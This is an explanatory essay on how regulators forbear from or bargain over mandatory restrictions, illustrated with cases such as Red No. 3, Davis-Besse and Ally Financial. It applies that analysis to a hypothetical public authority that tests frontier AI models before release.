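# Regulator discretion over mandatory restrictions: forbearance, coercive bargaining and frontier AI

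## What a mandatory restriction is and where discretion remains

A mandatory restriction is a limit on what a firm may do that must by law apply once a stated condition holds. Legislatures use such restrictions when they do not want officials to weigh each case afresh. For instance, a bank that runs short of capital must stop paying dividends, and a food colouring that causes cancer in animals must leave the market. In practice, officials often fail to impose these restrictions, impose them years late, or bargain over them. Discretion is an official's lawful or practical freedom to choose whether, when and how a restriction applies. A regulator may use it for forbearance, which means knowingly holding back a restriction that is due, or for coercive bargaining, which means using the threat of the restriction to obtain concessions that the regulator has no independent right to demand. The same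 choice arises over the most capable AI models wherever a public body's test results can decide whether a developer may release a model.

Red No. 3, a dye that gives sweets and cakes a cherry colour, shows how long a regulator can delay applying a mandatory rule. Under the Delaney Clause, which Congress enacted for colour additives in 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not authorise an additive once it has found that the additive causes cancer in people or animals. In 1990 the agency applied the clause and refused permanent authorisation for the dye in cosmetics and skin medicines because it caused cancer in rats. According to the FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3*, the agency announced in 1992 that it intended to revoke the dye's uses in food and swallowed medicines as well, but then decided not to act because of the resources required. It revoked those uses in January 2025, more than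 thirty years after it had applied the clause to cosmetics.

### "Shall", "may" and the other terms

A mandatory restriction comes into force when a condition, called its trigger, is met. The trigger may depend on a capital ratio, a pollution reading or a test result. A firm can set it off without having done anything wrong, so a restriction differs from a sanction in the everyday sense of a punishment.

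American administrative law uses "sanction" more widely. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, is the general statute on how federal agencies act. Its definition of a sanction includes any prohibition, limitation or other condition that affects a person's freedom, along with fines and the suspension of licences. It also includes the "withholding of relief", and relief includes an exemption or exception, so an agency that refuses to exempt a firm is sanctioning it under the statute. The Act defines a licence just as broadly, to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, statutory exemption or any other form of permission.

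Whether an official must act or merely may act usually depends on a single verb. In *Kingdomware Techs., Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law under which contracting officers at the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" contracts through a competition limited to veteran-owned small businesses if they reasonably expect at least two such firms to bid at a fair price. The department argued that it could skip this step once it had met its annual targets. The Court unanimously disagreed, because "shall" usually connotes a requirement while "may" implies discretion, and Congress had used "may" in the neighbouring subsections, so it evidently knew the difference. The duty still depends on an official's judgment, however, because it applies only when the officer reasonably expects two such bids.

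Sometimes "shall" binds officials even less than that. A Colorado statute said police "shall arrest" a person, or seek a warrant if arrest was impractical, when they had probable cause to believe the person had violated a restraining order. One evening in June 1999, Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the Castle Rock police to enforce such an order against her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters. Officers told her to wait, and he murdered the children. She sued the town. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutionally protected entitlement to enforcement, and doubted that Colorado had made enforcement mandatory. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that police discretion had long coexisted with arrest statutes that seem mandatory. He quoted a commentary that attributed this to legislative history, scarce resources and "sheer physical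 impossibility", and wrote that a true mandate would need a stronger sign from the legislature. Two justices dissented. The case concerned policing and due process, not the regulation of firms, but it suggests that officials won't always do what a statute says they "shall" do.

Julia Black, a scholar of regulation, argues in *Managing Discretion* (2001) that writing more rules, or more precise ones, does not reduce discretion in the way reformers have long hoped, because someone must still interpret each rule and decide what the facts are. Anyone, at any level, who considers whether a practice conforms to the law is exercising discretion. She draws on field studies in which inspectors used temporary definitions of compliance, tolerating for a while conditions that fell short of the rule. Most of those studies followed health, safety and environmental inspectors, and Black cautions against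 generalizing from them to every agency, but her point about interpretation does not depend on them.

### Five points at which officials still choose

Even when a statute uses the word "shall", officials can still have discretion in measuring the trigger, classifying the result, deciding when to act, waiving the restriction, and deciding when to lift it.

Even measurement, which looks like the most mechanical of these, leaves room for discretion. Under the US Clean Air Act, most areas that miss the ozone standard by their deadline move into a stricter class "by operation of law", with heavier planning duties. To test attainment, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averages each monitor's fourth-highest daily reading from each of three years and compares the result with 0.070 parts per million. (A day's reading is its highest eight-hour average.) But the agency must exclude readings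 caused by an "exceptional event" such as a wildfire if the state proves the cause "to the Administrator's satisfaction". If two of a year's four highest readings are excluded, the sixth-highest replaces the fourth in the average, which can be enough to bring the average within the standard.

Detroit missed its 2021 deadline for meeting the air-quality standard and moved into a stricter class on February 1, 2023. A few days earlier, Michigan had asked the EPA to disregard one monitor's readings for June 24 and 25, 2022, blaming smoke from Canadian fires. EPA staff had advised the state as it prepared the request, and the agency agreed to it within four days. Without those two days, Detroit met the standard for 2020 to 2022, and in May 2023 the EPA suspended a set of planning requirements for as long as the area kept meeting the standard. Objectors disputed that smoke was to blame. They noted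 that brown carbon, a marker of burning wood, had peaked the day before the two excluded days, and that a regional screening analysis showed no high peak in fine particles. They also urged the agency to wait for another summer's data. In *Air Plan Approval; Michigan; Clean Data Determination for the Detroit Area* (2023), the EPA replied that it had weighed all the evidence together and was exercising its discretion to issue the determination. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2025), the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of the two days but struck down a separate decision that had moved Detroit out of the non-attainment category.

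Once officials have a measurement, they must still decide whether it fits the category named in the statute. Under the Delaney Clause (GovInfo), a colour additive "shall not be listed" for uses that people will swallow if the Secretary finds that it induces cancer. Under FDA regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the head of the agency decides, on the judgement of qualified scientists, whether cancer has occurred and whether the additive caused it. If the data do not establish both facts, the clause does not apply and the additive may stay on the market if it is otherwise safe. A federal appeals court called the clause "extraordinarily rigid", as quoted in DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3* (2025), but it is rigid only once the finding has been made. The agency's discretion before the finding is also limited. When the FDA (2025) revoked the food uses of Red No. 3, it stated that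 the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans. It still had to revoke them, because the clause did not allow it to consider whether the cancer in animals mattered for humans.

The FDA did control the timing, and it could delay without denying that the clause applied. The clause sets no deadline for making a finding or revoking an existing approval, and the agency saw no danger to people that would have made Red No. 3 a higher priority. It returned to the matter only because the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, and others petitioned in 2022, relying on the FDA's own 1990 conclusions. Even then, the order gave food manufacturers until January 2027 and drug manufacturers until January 2028 to reformulate.

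A waiver is different because it is a formal decision, under a power given by law, that a restriction will not apply in a particular case. The Clean Air Act, for example, allows a one-year extension of an attainment deadline if a state meets two criteria. In March 2025, nine months after the original deadline had passed, the EPA proposed to extend California's deadline for meeting an older ozone standard in the Coachella Valley from June 15, 2024 to June 15, 2025. Even so, the state had to apply, the agency had to find that it met the criteria, and the public could comment. People who objected to the FDA's inaction over Red No. 3 had no comparable document to dispute.

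The regulator's remaining choice is when to end a restriction already in force. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after several drove into a construction closure and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the bar stays until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions", which means evidence that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department will review that evidence itself, and it has reason to be demanding because the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and an earlier round of fixes. But "effective" doesn't specify a number of miles or an error rate,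 and "other roadway situations" could cover a lot, so the department will have to judge when Waymo has done enough, whatever led it to impose the bar.

### Licensing AI models, and a hypothetical authority

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models now available. Policy debates often return to two ways of controlling the release of such models, pre-release evaluation and licensing. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model before the public can use it, to learn whether it can do specified dangerous things and whether the developer's safeguards prevent them. Licensing requires the developer to get a government's permission to release the model, and perhaps to build it.

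Licensing entered the American debate in the first half of 2023, when Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime and witnesses discussed the idea at a Senate hearing in May. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the fullest early treatment. The white paper's two dozen contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim in it. The paper distinguished a supervisory authority, which punishes breaches of safety standards after the fact, from a licence, which a developer needs beforehand. To get and keep a deployment licence, which would resemble drug approval, a developer would have to show that it complied with set safety standards. A development licence would apply earlier, on the reasoning that thieves can steal a model before its release and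 that companies already use models internally by then. Risk assessments would determine whether a developer released a model freely, with added safeguards or not at all.

The white paper considered licensing warranted only for the riskiest activities and warned that premature rules could lock in poor standards. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods. Officials would therefore have to use their discretion to decide which models the definition covers and how to interpret evaluation results.

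A simplified statute makes it easier to see where the choices fall. Real authorities in the United States and the European Union work under messier laws. Suppose that a legislature enacts this rule: no developer shall release a frontier model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold without adequate safeguards. The capability in question is enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. An evaluation authority, meaning a public body that tests frontier models and whose findings can decide whether developers may release them, administers the rule. Its powers and duties are these:

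- The developer must hand the model over before release and must hold it back while the authority runs the test. The statute sets no time limit.
- The authority judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.
- The bar on release takes effect when the authority records a finding that the model has crossed the threshold and lacks adequate safeguards. If the test ends and the authority records no such finding, the developer may release.
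- The authority can lift the bar, either by exempting a particular release or by accepting that the developer has since put the safeguards right.

The authority first has discretion in how it measures the trigger. Its testers choose which version of the model to examine, how many attempts to give it, what extra tools to supply and how hard to try to elicit the dangerous ability. They also decide which runs to discard. If the testing software fails halfway through a run that is going badly, someone has to decide whether the result counts, much as the EPA had to decide whether two smoky days counted.

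Classifying an AI model is harder than classifying the dye was. It is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold if it guides a novice through most of the steps but fails at the last one, or whether safeguards are adequate if they stop 99 harmful requests in 100. The FDA had to settle a question of cause, which more data could in principle answer. More data cannot show whether safeguards are adequate until someone decides how much risk to accept, and under this statute the authority makes that decision too.

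An authority's delay can hurt or help the developer. The developer must wait while the test runs, so an authority that tests slowly keeps the model off the market without finding anything against it. After the test, an authority that has seen a bad result but delays recording it allows the developer to release the model. Under a pure licence, delay at any stage would hurt the developer, who could not release the model until the authority approved.

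The authority might also record the finding and then waive the bar, for example by letting a developer supply the model to a list of vetted laboratories. The statute as described gives no criteria for such a waiver, unlike the provision California used for the Coachella Valley.

If the restriction stays in place, the developer will eventually return with improved safeguards and ask the authority to lift it. The authority then decides whether to require a rerun of the whole test, a narrower check of the weakness it found, or only the developer's own report. If it requires the whole test, it must interpret new measurements and judge again whether the safeguards are adequate, while the model stays off the market.

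## Forbearance: leaving a restriction unimposed

Forbearance is a regulator's deliberate and revocable choice not to impose a restriction that it knows is due. This definition adapts the phrase "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" from *Forbearance* (2016) by the political scientist Alisha Holland. Holland argued that politicians, particularly in developing countries, often withhold sanctions to win votes when observers assume that the state is too weak to act. Her examples include squatting and street vending in Latin America. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, reported in *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015), 60 per cent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, against 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Officials can therefore forbear openly and without being bribed.

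Holland's definition needs some adjustment before it fits the regulation of firms. She writes about violations, but a mandatory restriction can be triggered without one, as when a bank's capital drops too low. Her decision-makers are politicians who want to please voters, while a regulator may have other motives. Her three conditions still apply: the government must be able to enforce, it must choose not to, and it must keep the right to reverse that choice.

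### Telling forbearance from other kinds of inaction

A regulator that has not noticed the trigger is not forbearing, because it has not decided anything. Environmental agencies miss a great deal. Rechtschaffen (2004), in *Promoting Pragmatic Risk Regulation*, cites a 1996 estimate that at least 700,000 American facilities were subject to federal environmental laws, while federal and state officials together made fewer than 100,000 inspections a year. But most of these statutes let officials choose which sites to inspect, so a regulator can deliberately avoid learning about something it would rather not act on.

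Holland also excludes governments that lack the staff or money to enforce, but she admits the line is hard to draw, because a government can withdraw resources to avoid enforcing. The FDA blamed a lack of resources for leaving Red No. 3 in food, but it had already acted against the same dye in cosmetics, so its inaction looks more like a choice than an inability to act.

A waiver removes a duty. When the EPA extends an attainment deadline under the Clean Air Act, for example, the area is no longer late. A firm that benefits from forbearance still has its original duty. Deacon, in the *Yale Law Journal*, uses the term differently, applying "administrative forbearance authority" to an agency's power to strip a statutory provision of its legal force. That power removes the duty, so it belongs with waivers and exemptions.

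An exemption by rule takes a whole class of firms outside the restriction in advance, but agencies sometimes reach nearly the same result without changing any rule. Over several years the EPA announced that it would not pursue homeowners, very small contributors of waste and some other groups for clean-up costs under Superfund, the federal law on contaminated sites, although the statute allowed such claims. This was forbearance towards a class because the agency could have withdrawn the policy, whereas an amnesty would have given up the claims for good.

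Forbearance leaves the firm exposed because the regulator can revoke it. Holland explains that people who benefit from forbearance live with legal insecurity, and that politicians gain leverage by keeping the information and procedures they would need to enforce later. A written decision does not remove the insecurity. President Obama's 2012 order suspending the deportation of people brought to the United States as children was a formal document, but his successor could reverse it.

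Leniency can end quickly, as American power companies found. The Clean Air Act's new source review programme requires a plant to install modern pollution controls when it undergoes a major modification. For years, as Rechtschaffen recounts, many companies passed off major overhauls as routine maintenance, and the EPA enforced the requirement inconsistently or not at all. Under President Clinton the agency began to investigate and sue. Under President Bush it relaxed the rules and said it would drop investigations into about fifty facilities, then announced that it would continue prosecuting after all. A company that had rebuilt a boiler while enforcement was lax could not tell which policy it would face. That uncertainty gives a firm a reason to keep the regulator happy even if the regulator has asked for nothing.

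### The case for leniency, and the trouble with it

Defenders of forbearance argue that a rule has to cover cases its drafters never saw, so it will sometimes catch a firm for which compliance costs far more than the public gains. An official who deals with the firm can see this and choose not to enforce the rule. But that official hears mostly from the firm. Rechtschaffen quotes another legal scholar, Matthew Zinn, who points out that an enforcement officer may understand a firm's costs better than the rule's drafters did, but will probably know less about how much the pollution harms everyone else.

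Officials can also be too quick to believe that a firm cannot comply. When California tightened its limits on selenium, a toxic pollutant that oil refineries were discharging into San Francisco Bay, Unocal and two other refiners argued that technology did not allow them to meet the limits. The state gave them five more years in a settlement that brought it $2 million. Several other refineries under the same limits eventually complied. Leniency may also make bad rules harder to remove. *The Enforcement Mess* (Price, 2020) argues that blanket non-enforcement policies may undermine efforts to repeal unnecessary laws, presumably because the people who would have campaigned for repeal no longer need it.

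Few people would object to leniency towards harmless breaches, since pursuing them wastes an inspector's time, but regulators have also been lenient about fatal ones. Under US workplace-safety law, an employer who causes a worker's death by wilfully violating safety requirements commits a crime. Rechtschaffen cites a *New York Times* investigation of 1,242 deaths between 1982 and 2002 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had itself attributed to wilful violations. In 93 per cent of those cases, the agency declined to refer the employer for prosecution. Officials also sometimes cannot tell whether a breach is harmless without imposing the restriction, as when inspectors cannot examine a machine until someone switches it off.

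Another argument for forbearance is that cooperation gives regulators information. Black describes a style of enforcement in which officials persuade, educate and bargain, more to repair the harm and secure future compliance than to punish. According to Rechtschaffen, Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution control found this approach very effective. The EPA has tried a similar approach, treating firms more leniently if they find, disclose and correct their own violations. One of its regional offices gave small steel mills six months to audit themselves, after which it would inspect every mill that had not done so. Agency staff believed that such programmes improved compliance, but had not measured the improvement.

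The steel mills' six months came with a threat, however, and a firm that faces no threat has little reason to confess. Cooperation can also make the regulator dependent on the industry. Firms deal with an agency every day and hold information it cannot work without, while environmental groups appear only occasionally. Over time, officials may come to see problems as the industry does.

The strongest argument for forbearance is that imposing a restriction can do more damage than the breach. Bank supervisors reason this way when they fear that closing one weak bank will start a panic. During California's electricity shortage of 2000 and 2001, the state wanted "peaker" plants, which often have few pollution controls, to run for longer than their permits allowed. Regulators signed agreements that let the operators make mitigation payments instead of complying. But the people who would breathe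 the extra pollution had not agreed to this. One of the plants was in a predominantly African-American part of San Francisco, and community groups eventually forced its owner, Mirant, to keep to its permit. A firm can also create an emergency by planning badly, then argue against a restriction by citing the harm that stopping would do.

### Notices of Enforcement Discretion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has a procedure based on that last argument. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. If a backup pump fails and the operator cannot repair it in the time allowed, the plant may have to shut down. But according to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), a reactor is safest when it is shut down or running at power, and moving between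 the two can raise the risk. Where a shutdown would bring no corresponding safety benefit, the operator may ask for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion, which lets the plant keep running briefly.

A notice is almost pure forbearance. It does not change the licence. In earlier guidance, NRC staff accepted that the plant would be violating its licence and that the agency was choosing not to enforce the licence for a specified time. The agency may still penalise the operator for whatever caused the problem. It has no duty to grant a notice, and it can still take any action that safety requires.

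The NRC grants a notice only if the operator could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and not for routine maintenance. If there is time to amend the licence, even by an emergency amendment, the operator should do that instead. The operator must also show that compensatory actions, such as posting fire watches or stopping other maintenance, will prevent any net increase in risk.

One measure of that risk is the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

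added probability = (yearly frequency with the equipment out of service − normal yearly frequency) × length of the relief in years

Suppose a broken pump raises the frequency of core damage from 2 in 100,000 a year to 7 in 100,000, and the operator wants three more days. The added probability of core damage over those days is 5 in 100,000 multiplied by 3/365, or about 1 in 2.4 million, before counting any compensatory action. The procedure is still in use. In 2026 the NRC moved to renew its approval for collecting operators' requests, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*.

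### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

The NRC granted a less orderly kind of relief to Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor owned by FirstEnergy. A heavy steel cap called the vessel head closes the top of such a reactor, and dozens of metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. In early 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of their nozzles. A crack that went all the way around could make a nozzle shoot out and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting the reactor down. On August 3, the NRC asked the owners of the twelve most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

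*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (NRC inspector general, 2002) reconstructs what followed. By mid-November every plant but Davis-Besse had inspected, agreed to inspect by the deadline or, in one case, obtained a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on March 30, 2002. It sent photographs of the vessel head from earlier shutdowns, but NRC staff found them too poor to justify an exception. All six reactors of similar design had turned out to have cracks. On November 16 the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant down by the deadline, with a memorandum calling operation beyond that date without an inspection "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners five days later.

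Around November 27 a senior NRC manager called FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. By that afternoon NRC staff had a list of FirstEnergy's commitments. The company would shut down the reactor by February 16, the earliest date it could get new fuel, and inspect every nozzle. Until then it would lower the reactor's coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, limit maintenance on the backup safety systems and provide extra training and dedicated staff.

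The next day, a dozen or so NRC staff met and voted twice. The chairman first asked whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. He then asked a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to shoot out or some other serious event was likely to occur before February 16, and everyone agreed that it was unlikely. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. The director dropped the order on November 29.

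Davis-Besse shut down on February 16 as agreed. Inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 nozzles. In March, workers repairing the damage discovered a cavity beside one nozzle that the inspector general put at about five inches long and up to five inches wide. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the lining as slightly bulging, with evidence of cracking. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

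The inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners rejected this, along with most of his other findings. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the agency had always allowed owners to justify a later date, that the staff had unanimously judged the later date safe, and that the nozzle cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion, so he thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

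Meserve was right that a decision about cracks should be judged by what the staff knew about cracks, but the staff's ignorance of the corrosion was partly the agency's fault. French operators had met the same problem in the previous decade, and an internal NRC memorandum of 1994 had recognised that leaking coolant could corrode a vessel head. GAO's consultants concluded that the staff should have anticipated the corrosion. It had probably been developing for several years, so the extra weeks prolonged the hazard but did not create it.

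The NRC's own risk estimate did not support the delay very well either. The staff put the chance of a nozzle failure that drained coolant at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such an accident would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these imply a core damage risk of roughly 1 in 18,500 a year, which the agency converted to about 1 in 200,000 for the seven extra weeks. Its guidance on relaxing technical specifications treats any risk above 1 in 2 million as unacceptable. NRC officials told GAO that they had accepted the figure because the situation was temporary and they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

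Whether this was forbearance depends on whether the NRC knew that a shutdown was required. FirstEnergy's licence required one within 30 hours if the operator identified a leak through the pressure boundary, the barrier that keeps the coolant in. The company's own analysis suggested that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak, and NRC staff were reluctant to act without proof. GAO called this a Catch-22, since the NRC could get the proof only by shutting the plant down. On a strict reading, then, the agency did not know that this restriction was due. This is a weakness in the definition, because a regulator that postpones an inspection also delays learning the facts that would oblige it to act.

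The draft order is better evidence of forbearance. The NRC may shut down a plant when it lacks reasonable assurance of safety, and its director had written that he lacked it. He later told the inspector general that he never had enough legal basis for the order. The inspector general found no one else who shared that doubt, and the commissioners were certain that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The agency therefore had the power to act and chose not to, although the commissioners would say that FirstEnergy's new evidence had removed the need.

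### What separates the two kinds of relief

Davis-Besse had an end date and compensating measures, as does a plant running under a Notice of Enforcement Discretion, and FirstEnergy kept to the date. But a licensee seeking a notice has to show that its measures cancel out the added risk. At Davis-Besse, one NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing" because running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff gave more weight to FirstEnergy's promise to dedicate an operator to starting emergency equipment if a nozzle failed. They learned only after accepting the offer that this person would also have other duties.

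The written reasons differ more. An operator requesting a notice must justify its safety basis and evaluate the possible consequences. The NRC, by contrast, kept no record of who attended the November 28 meeting or how they voted, and it did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002, a year after promising them. Meserve conceded that the staff should have written them down earlier. Without a written explanation from the time, GAO could find nothing in the agency's files to support or refute the charge that money had driven the decision, and could not judge whether the decision was reasonable. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report lacked balance, but a record made at the time would have answered GAO better.

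A notice also normally concerns a known fault, such as a broken pump, whose effect on risk engineers can estimate. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy was asking to delay the inspection that would show whether there was a fault. Notices are also meant for problems the operator could not reasonably have avoided, but FirstEnergy had almost five months' warning of the deadline.

In both cases the operator asked for relief, but FirstEnergy had been asking since September without success. It offered a February shutdown only after the NRC manager had told its president about the order and invited him to propose an alternative. An operator that wants a notice can read the conditions beforehand, whereas FirstEnergy had to work out what would satisfy the agency. NRC staff had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown. GAO recommended that the NRC write some, but the NRC disagreed.

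## Coercive bargaining: trading relief for concessions

In return for extra weeks of operation, FirstEnergy accepted an earlier shutdown than it wanted and a set of precautions. These concessions all concerned reactor safety, which is the NRC's responsibility whether or not an owner wants a favour. The NRC cannot order a company to cut its electricity prices, and lower prices would not make a cracked nozzle any safer. If the NRC manager had used the threat of a shutdown to get a price cut, that would have been coercive bargaining, because the NRC has no independent right to demand one, meaning a right it would hold even if the firm needed nothing.

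### Settlements, conditions, fines and bribes

In an ordinary settlement, the two sides disagree about whether the firm broke the law but agree on terms close to what a court might have ordered. *Bartering Rationality in Regulation* (Winter 1985) gives the example of American antitrust decrees. The government gets immediate compliance with its main demands, and the firm avoids an official finding that would help private parties sue it for three times their losses. A regulator can also bargain hard, by setting a short deadline or insisting on the maximum penalty, and still ask only for what the law lets it seek.

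A licence condition is a requirement that the law allows a regulator to attach to a permission, such as a cap on the hours a power plant may run. A regulator engages in coercive bargaining when it attaches a requirement the law does not allow, but a vague statute makes the two hard to tell apart. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for instance, must decide whether a merger serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and an official can defend almost any demand under that standard.

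A fine punishes a breach, and paying it does not normally buy permission to continue. Sometimes, though, paying a fine comes close to buying an exemption. Winter mentions developers who build higher than zoning rules allow, pay a fine and keep the building.

A bribe benefits the official or someone the official wants to favour, while the proceeds of coercive bargaining usually go to the public or to a public programme. Coercive bargaining can still resemble bribery. In an article for the Cato Institute, William Kovacic, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the law professor David Hyman imagine antitrust officials who approve mergers only if the companies donate to foundations run by the officials' own agencies. The officials would keep none of the money, but their agencies could spend it however they liked.

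### Threat or offer

When a regulator says "we will lift the bar if you do X", it can describe this as a favour while the firm describes it as extortion. Philosophers of coercion decide between the two by comparing the outcome with a baseline, which is how the firm would have stood without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the firm worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it would leave the firm better off, but the baseline is hard to choose.

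Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* gives the example of a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers should count, so the slave faces a threat.

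In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relied on rights instead. On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if making it is wrong and that person has no reasonable choice but to accept. A prosecutor who may properly bring a serious charge therefore does not coerce a defendant by accepting a plea to a lesser one, even if the defendant's options are grim.

Suppose that the hypothetical evaluation authority tells a developer it will lift the bar on a new model if government departments can use the model for free. If the model failed a fair test, the law required the bar, so the proposal is an offer. If the model was safe and the authority recorded an adverse finding anyway, the developer had a right to release it, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts differ if the authority has allowed the release of several similar models and then applies the statute to this developer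 alone. The developer could have predicted leniency and would prefer it, so by Nozick's rule the proposal is a threat. On Wertheimer's account it probably isn't coercion, because the authority may lawfully impose the bar, unless singling out one developer is itself wrong.

Wertheimer's baseline suits regulation better, since a firm should not acquire a right to leniency by having enjoyed it. But the baseline leaves out the other people a mandatory restriction protects. An authority that waives the restriction in return for free software trades away their protection, even if the developer is delighted. A bargain can therefore be an abuse of the restriction without wronging the firm.

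### What agencies give and get

Winter's study of German, British and American practice sorts these trades by what the agency gives up. His examples, all German, show how varied they are:

| The agency gives up | What happened | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural obstacles | In 1976, the city of Wilhelmshaven and its state promised the chemical company ICI quicker permit decisions, along with a harbour, a road and railway tracks | A promise to invest about DM 4 billion and create about 2,000 jobs |
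| A command | Konstanz never enforced its order that three large firms discharge their sewage into the city system | The firms sent some sewage through the system and withdrew a threat to relocate |
| The refusal of a permit | Authorities let owners turn houses into offices, which state rules prohibit without a permit | Payments into the local housing subsidy fund |
| A new regulation | In 1977, the interior minister agreed not to require deposits on bottles | Drinks firms promised not to introduce large plastic bottles or increase the share of throw-away containers |

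Winter also divides what the agency receives into partial compliance, payments and "extended benefits", meaning benefits that fit the agency's goals but go beyond what it may legally require. Partial compliance is the least troubling because the agency merely accepts less than it was owed. Coercive bargaining involves the other two. Firms also make threats, as in the Konstanz case.

Winter observed that an agency can barter only if the law gives it a clear power or duty to interfere. A mandatory rule can therefore strengthen an official's bargaining position even if the official does not intend to follow it. If courts openly let agencies discard rules whenever they preferred a deal, no one would enter negotiations expecting full enforcement, and the rule would give the agency less leverage.

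### Entitlement, nexus and proportion

Three tests help to separate acceptable trades from abusive ones: whether the restriction was really due (entitlement), whether the concession addresses the harm that the restriction exists to prevent (nexus), and whether the concession is no larger than that harm warrants (proportion). German law, as Winter describes it, similarly lets an agency make an agreement that no statute specifically authorises if the law does not forbid it, the agreement relates to the agency's basic goal, and the exchange is broadly proportional. American courts apply their own versions of nexus and proportion to some conditions on land-use permits.

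A restriction can be formally due and still be a pretext. Aaron Nielson, a scholar of administrative law, calls non-enforcement often beneficial in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2018). In a later essay, whose abstract appears in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Nonenforcement and the Dangers of Leveraging*, he accepts that some trades between regulators and firms are appropriate. But he worries that an agency may forgo enforcement to obtain ends beyond the mission Congress set for it, and that, to gain leverage, it may pursue technical violations it would otherwise have ignored. By that standard, an agency could trade leniency for better compliance with the statute it administers, but not for help with an unrelated cause. The entitlement test should therefore be whether the regulator would have imposed the restriction if it had wanted nothing from the firm.

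The case of Ally Financial, a large American car lender, shows how hard that can be to establish. In 2013 Ally needed the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator to approve a change in its legal status by a deadline. Meanwhile the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was investigating whether dealers who arranged Ally's loans gave minority borrowers worse terms, although the bureau has no authority over car dealers. Ally's former chief executive said that the bureau threatened to derail the approvals unless the company settled for $100 million and changed its lending. *Regulatory Leveraging*, a post by Kovacic and Hyman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that internal memos confirm the bureau's staff knew about the deadline. That doesn't prove they threatened to exploit it, so the accusation rests mainly on the executive's word. If Ally qualified for the approvals, the bureau should not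 have endangered them. The deadline would only have hurried a settlement the bureau could have sought anyway if it had good evidence of discrimination, but Kovacic and Hyman think its case was weak.

The nexus test produces clearer results. In 2016 the District of Columbia's utility regulator approved a merger between the power companies Exelon and Pepco on conditions that included moving offices to the city, hiring unionised workers and giving local charities an average of at least $1.9 million a year. It is hard to see how the charitable gifts would protect anyone from the merger's effects.

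But an official can often pass the nexus test by defining the harm more broadly. When Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick, the FTC had to review the deal for harm to competition. Its consumer protection staff wanted to use the review to obtain better privacy practices, while its competition staff did not want privacy to take over a merger case. The agency decided not to demand privacy changes, and declared that the "sole purpose" of merger review was to address harm to competition. Kovacic and Hyman point out that a broader definition of that harm would have let the FTC demand them.

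Proportion is harder to judge because the harm and the concession are rarely measured in the same units. An exception is the case of WakeMed, a North Carolina hospital system that had billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for overnight stays that no doctor had ordered. After an outside audit, WakeMed offered to refund $1.4 million, and Medicare accepted $1.2 million. Prosecutors later sought an outside monitor and $8 million in penalties, and WakeMed agreed in 2012. Allison, Conde and colleagues (2017), in *Regulating in the Shadows*, a critical paper for the Federalist Society, argue that WakeMed had no choice, because a conviction could have shut it out of Medicare.

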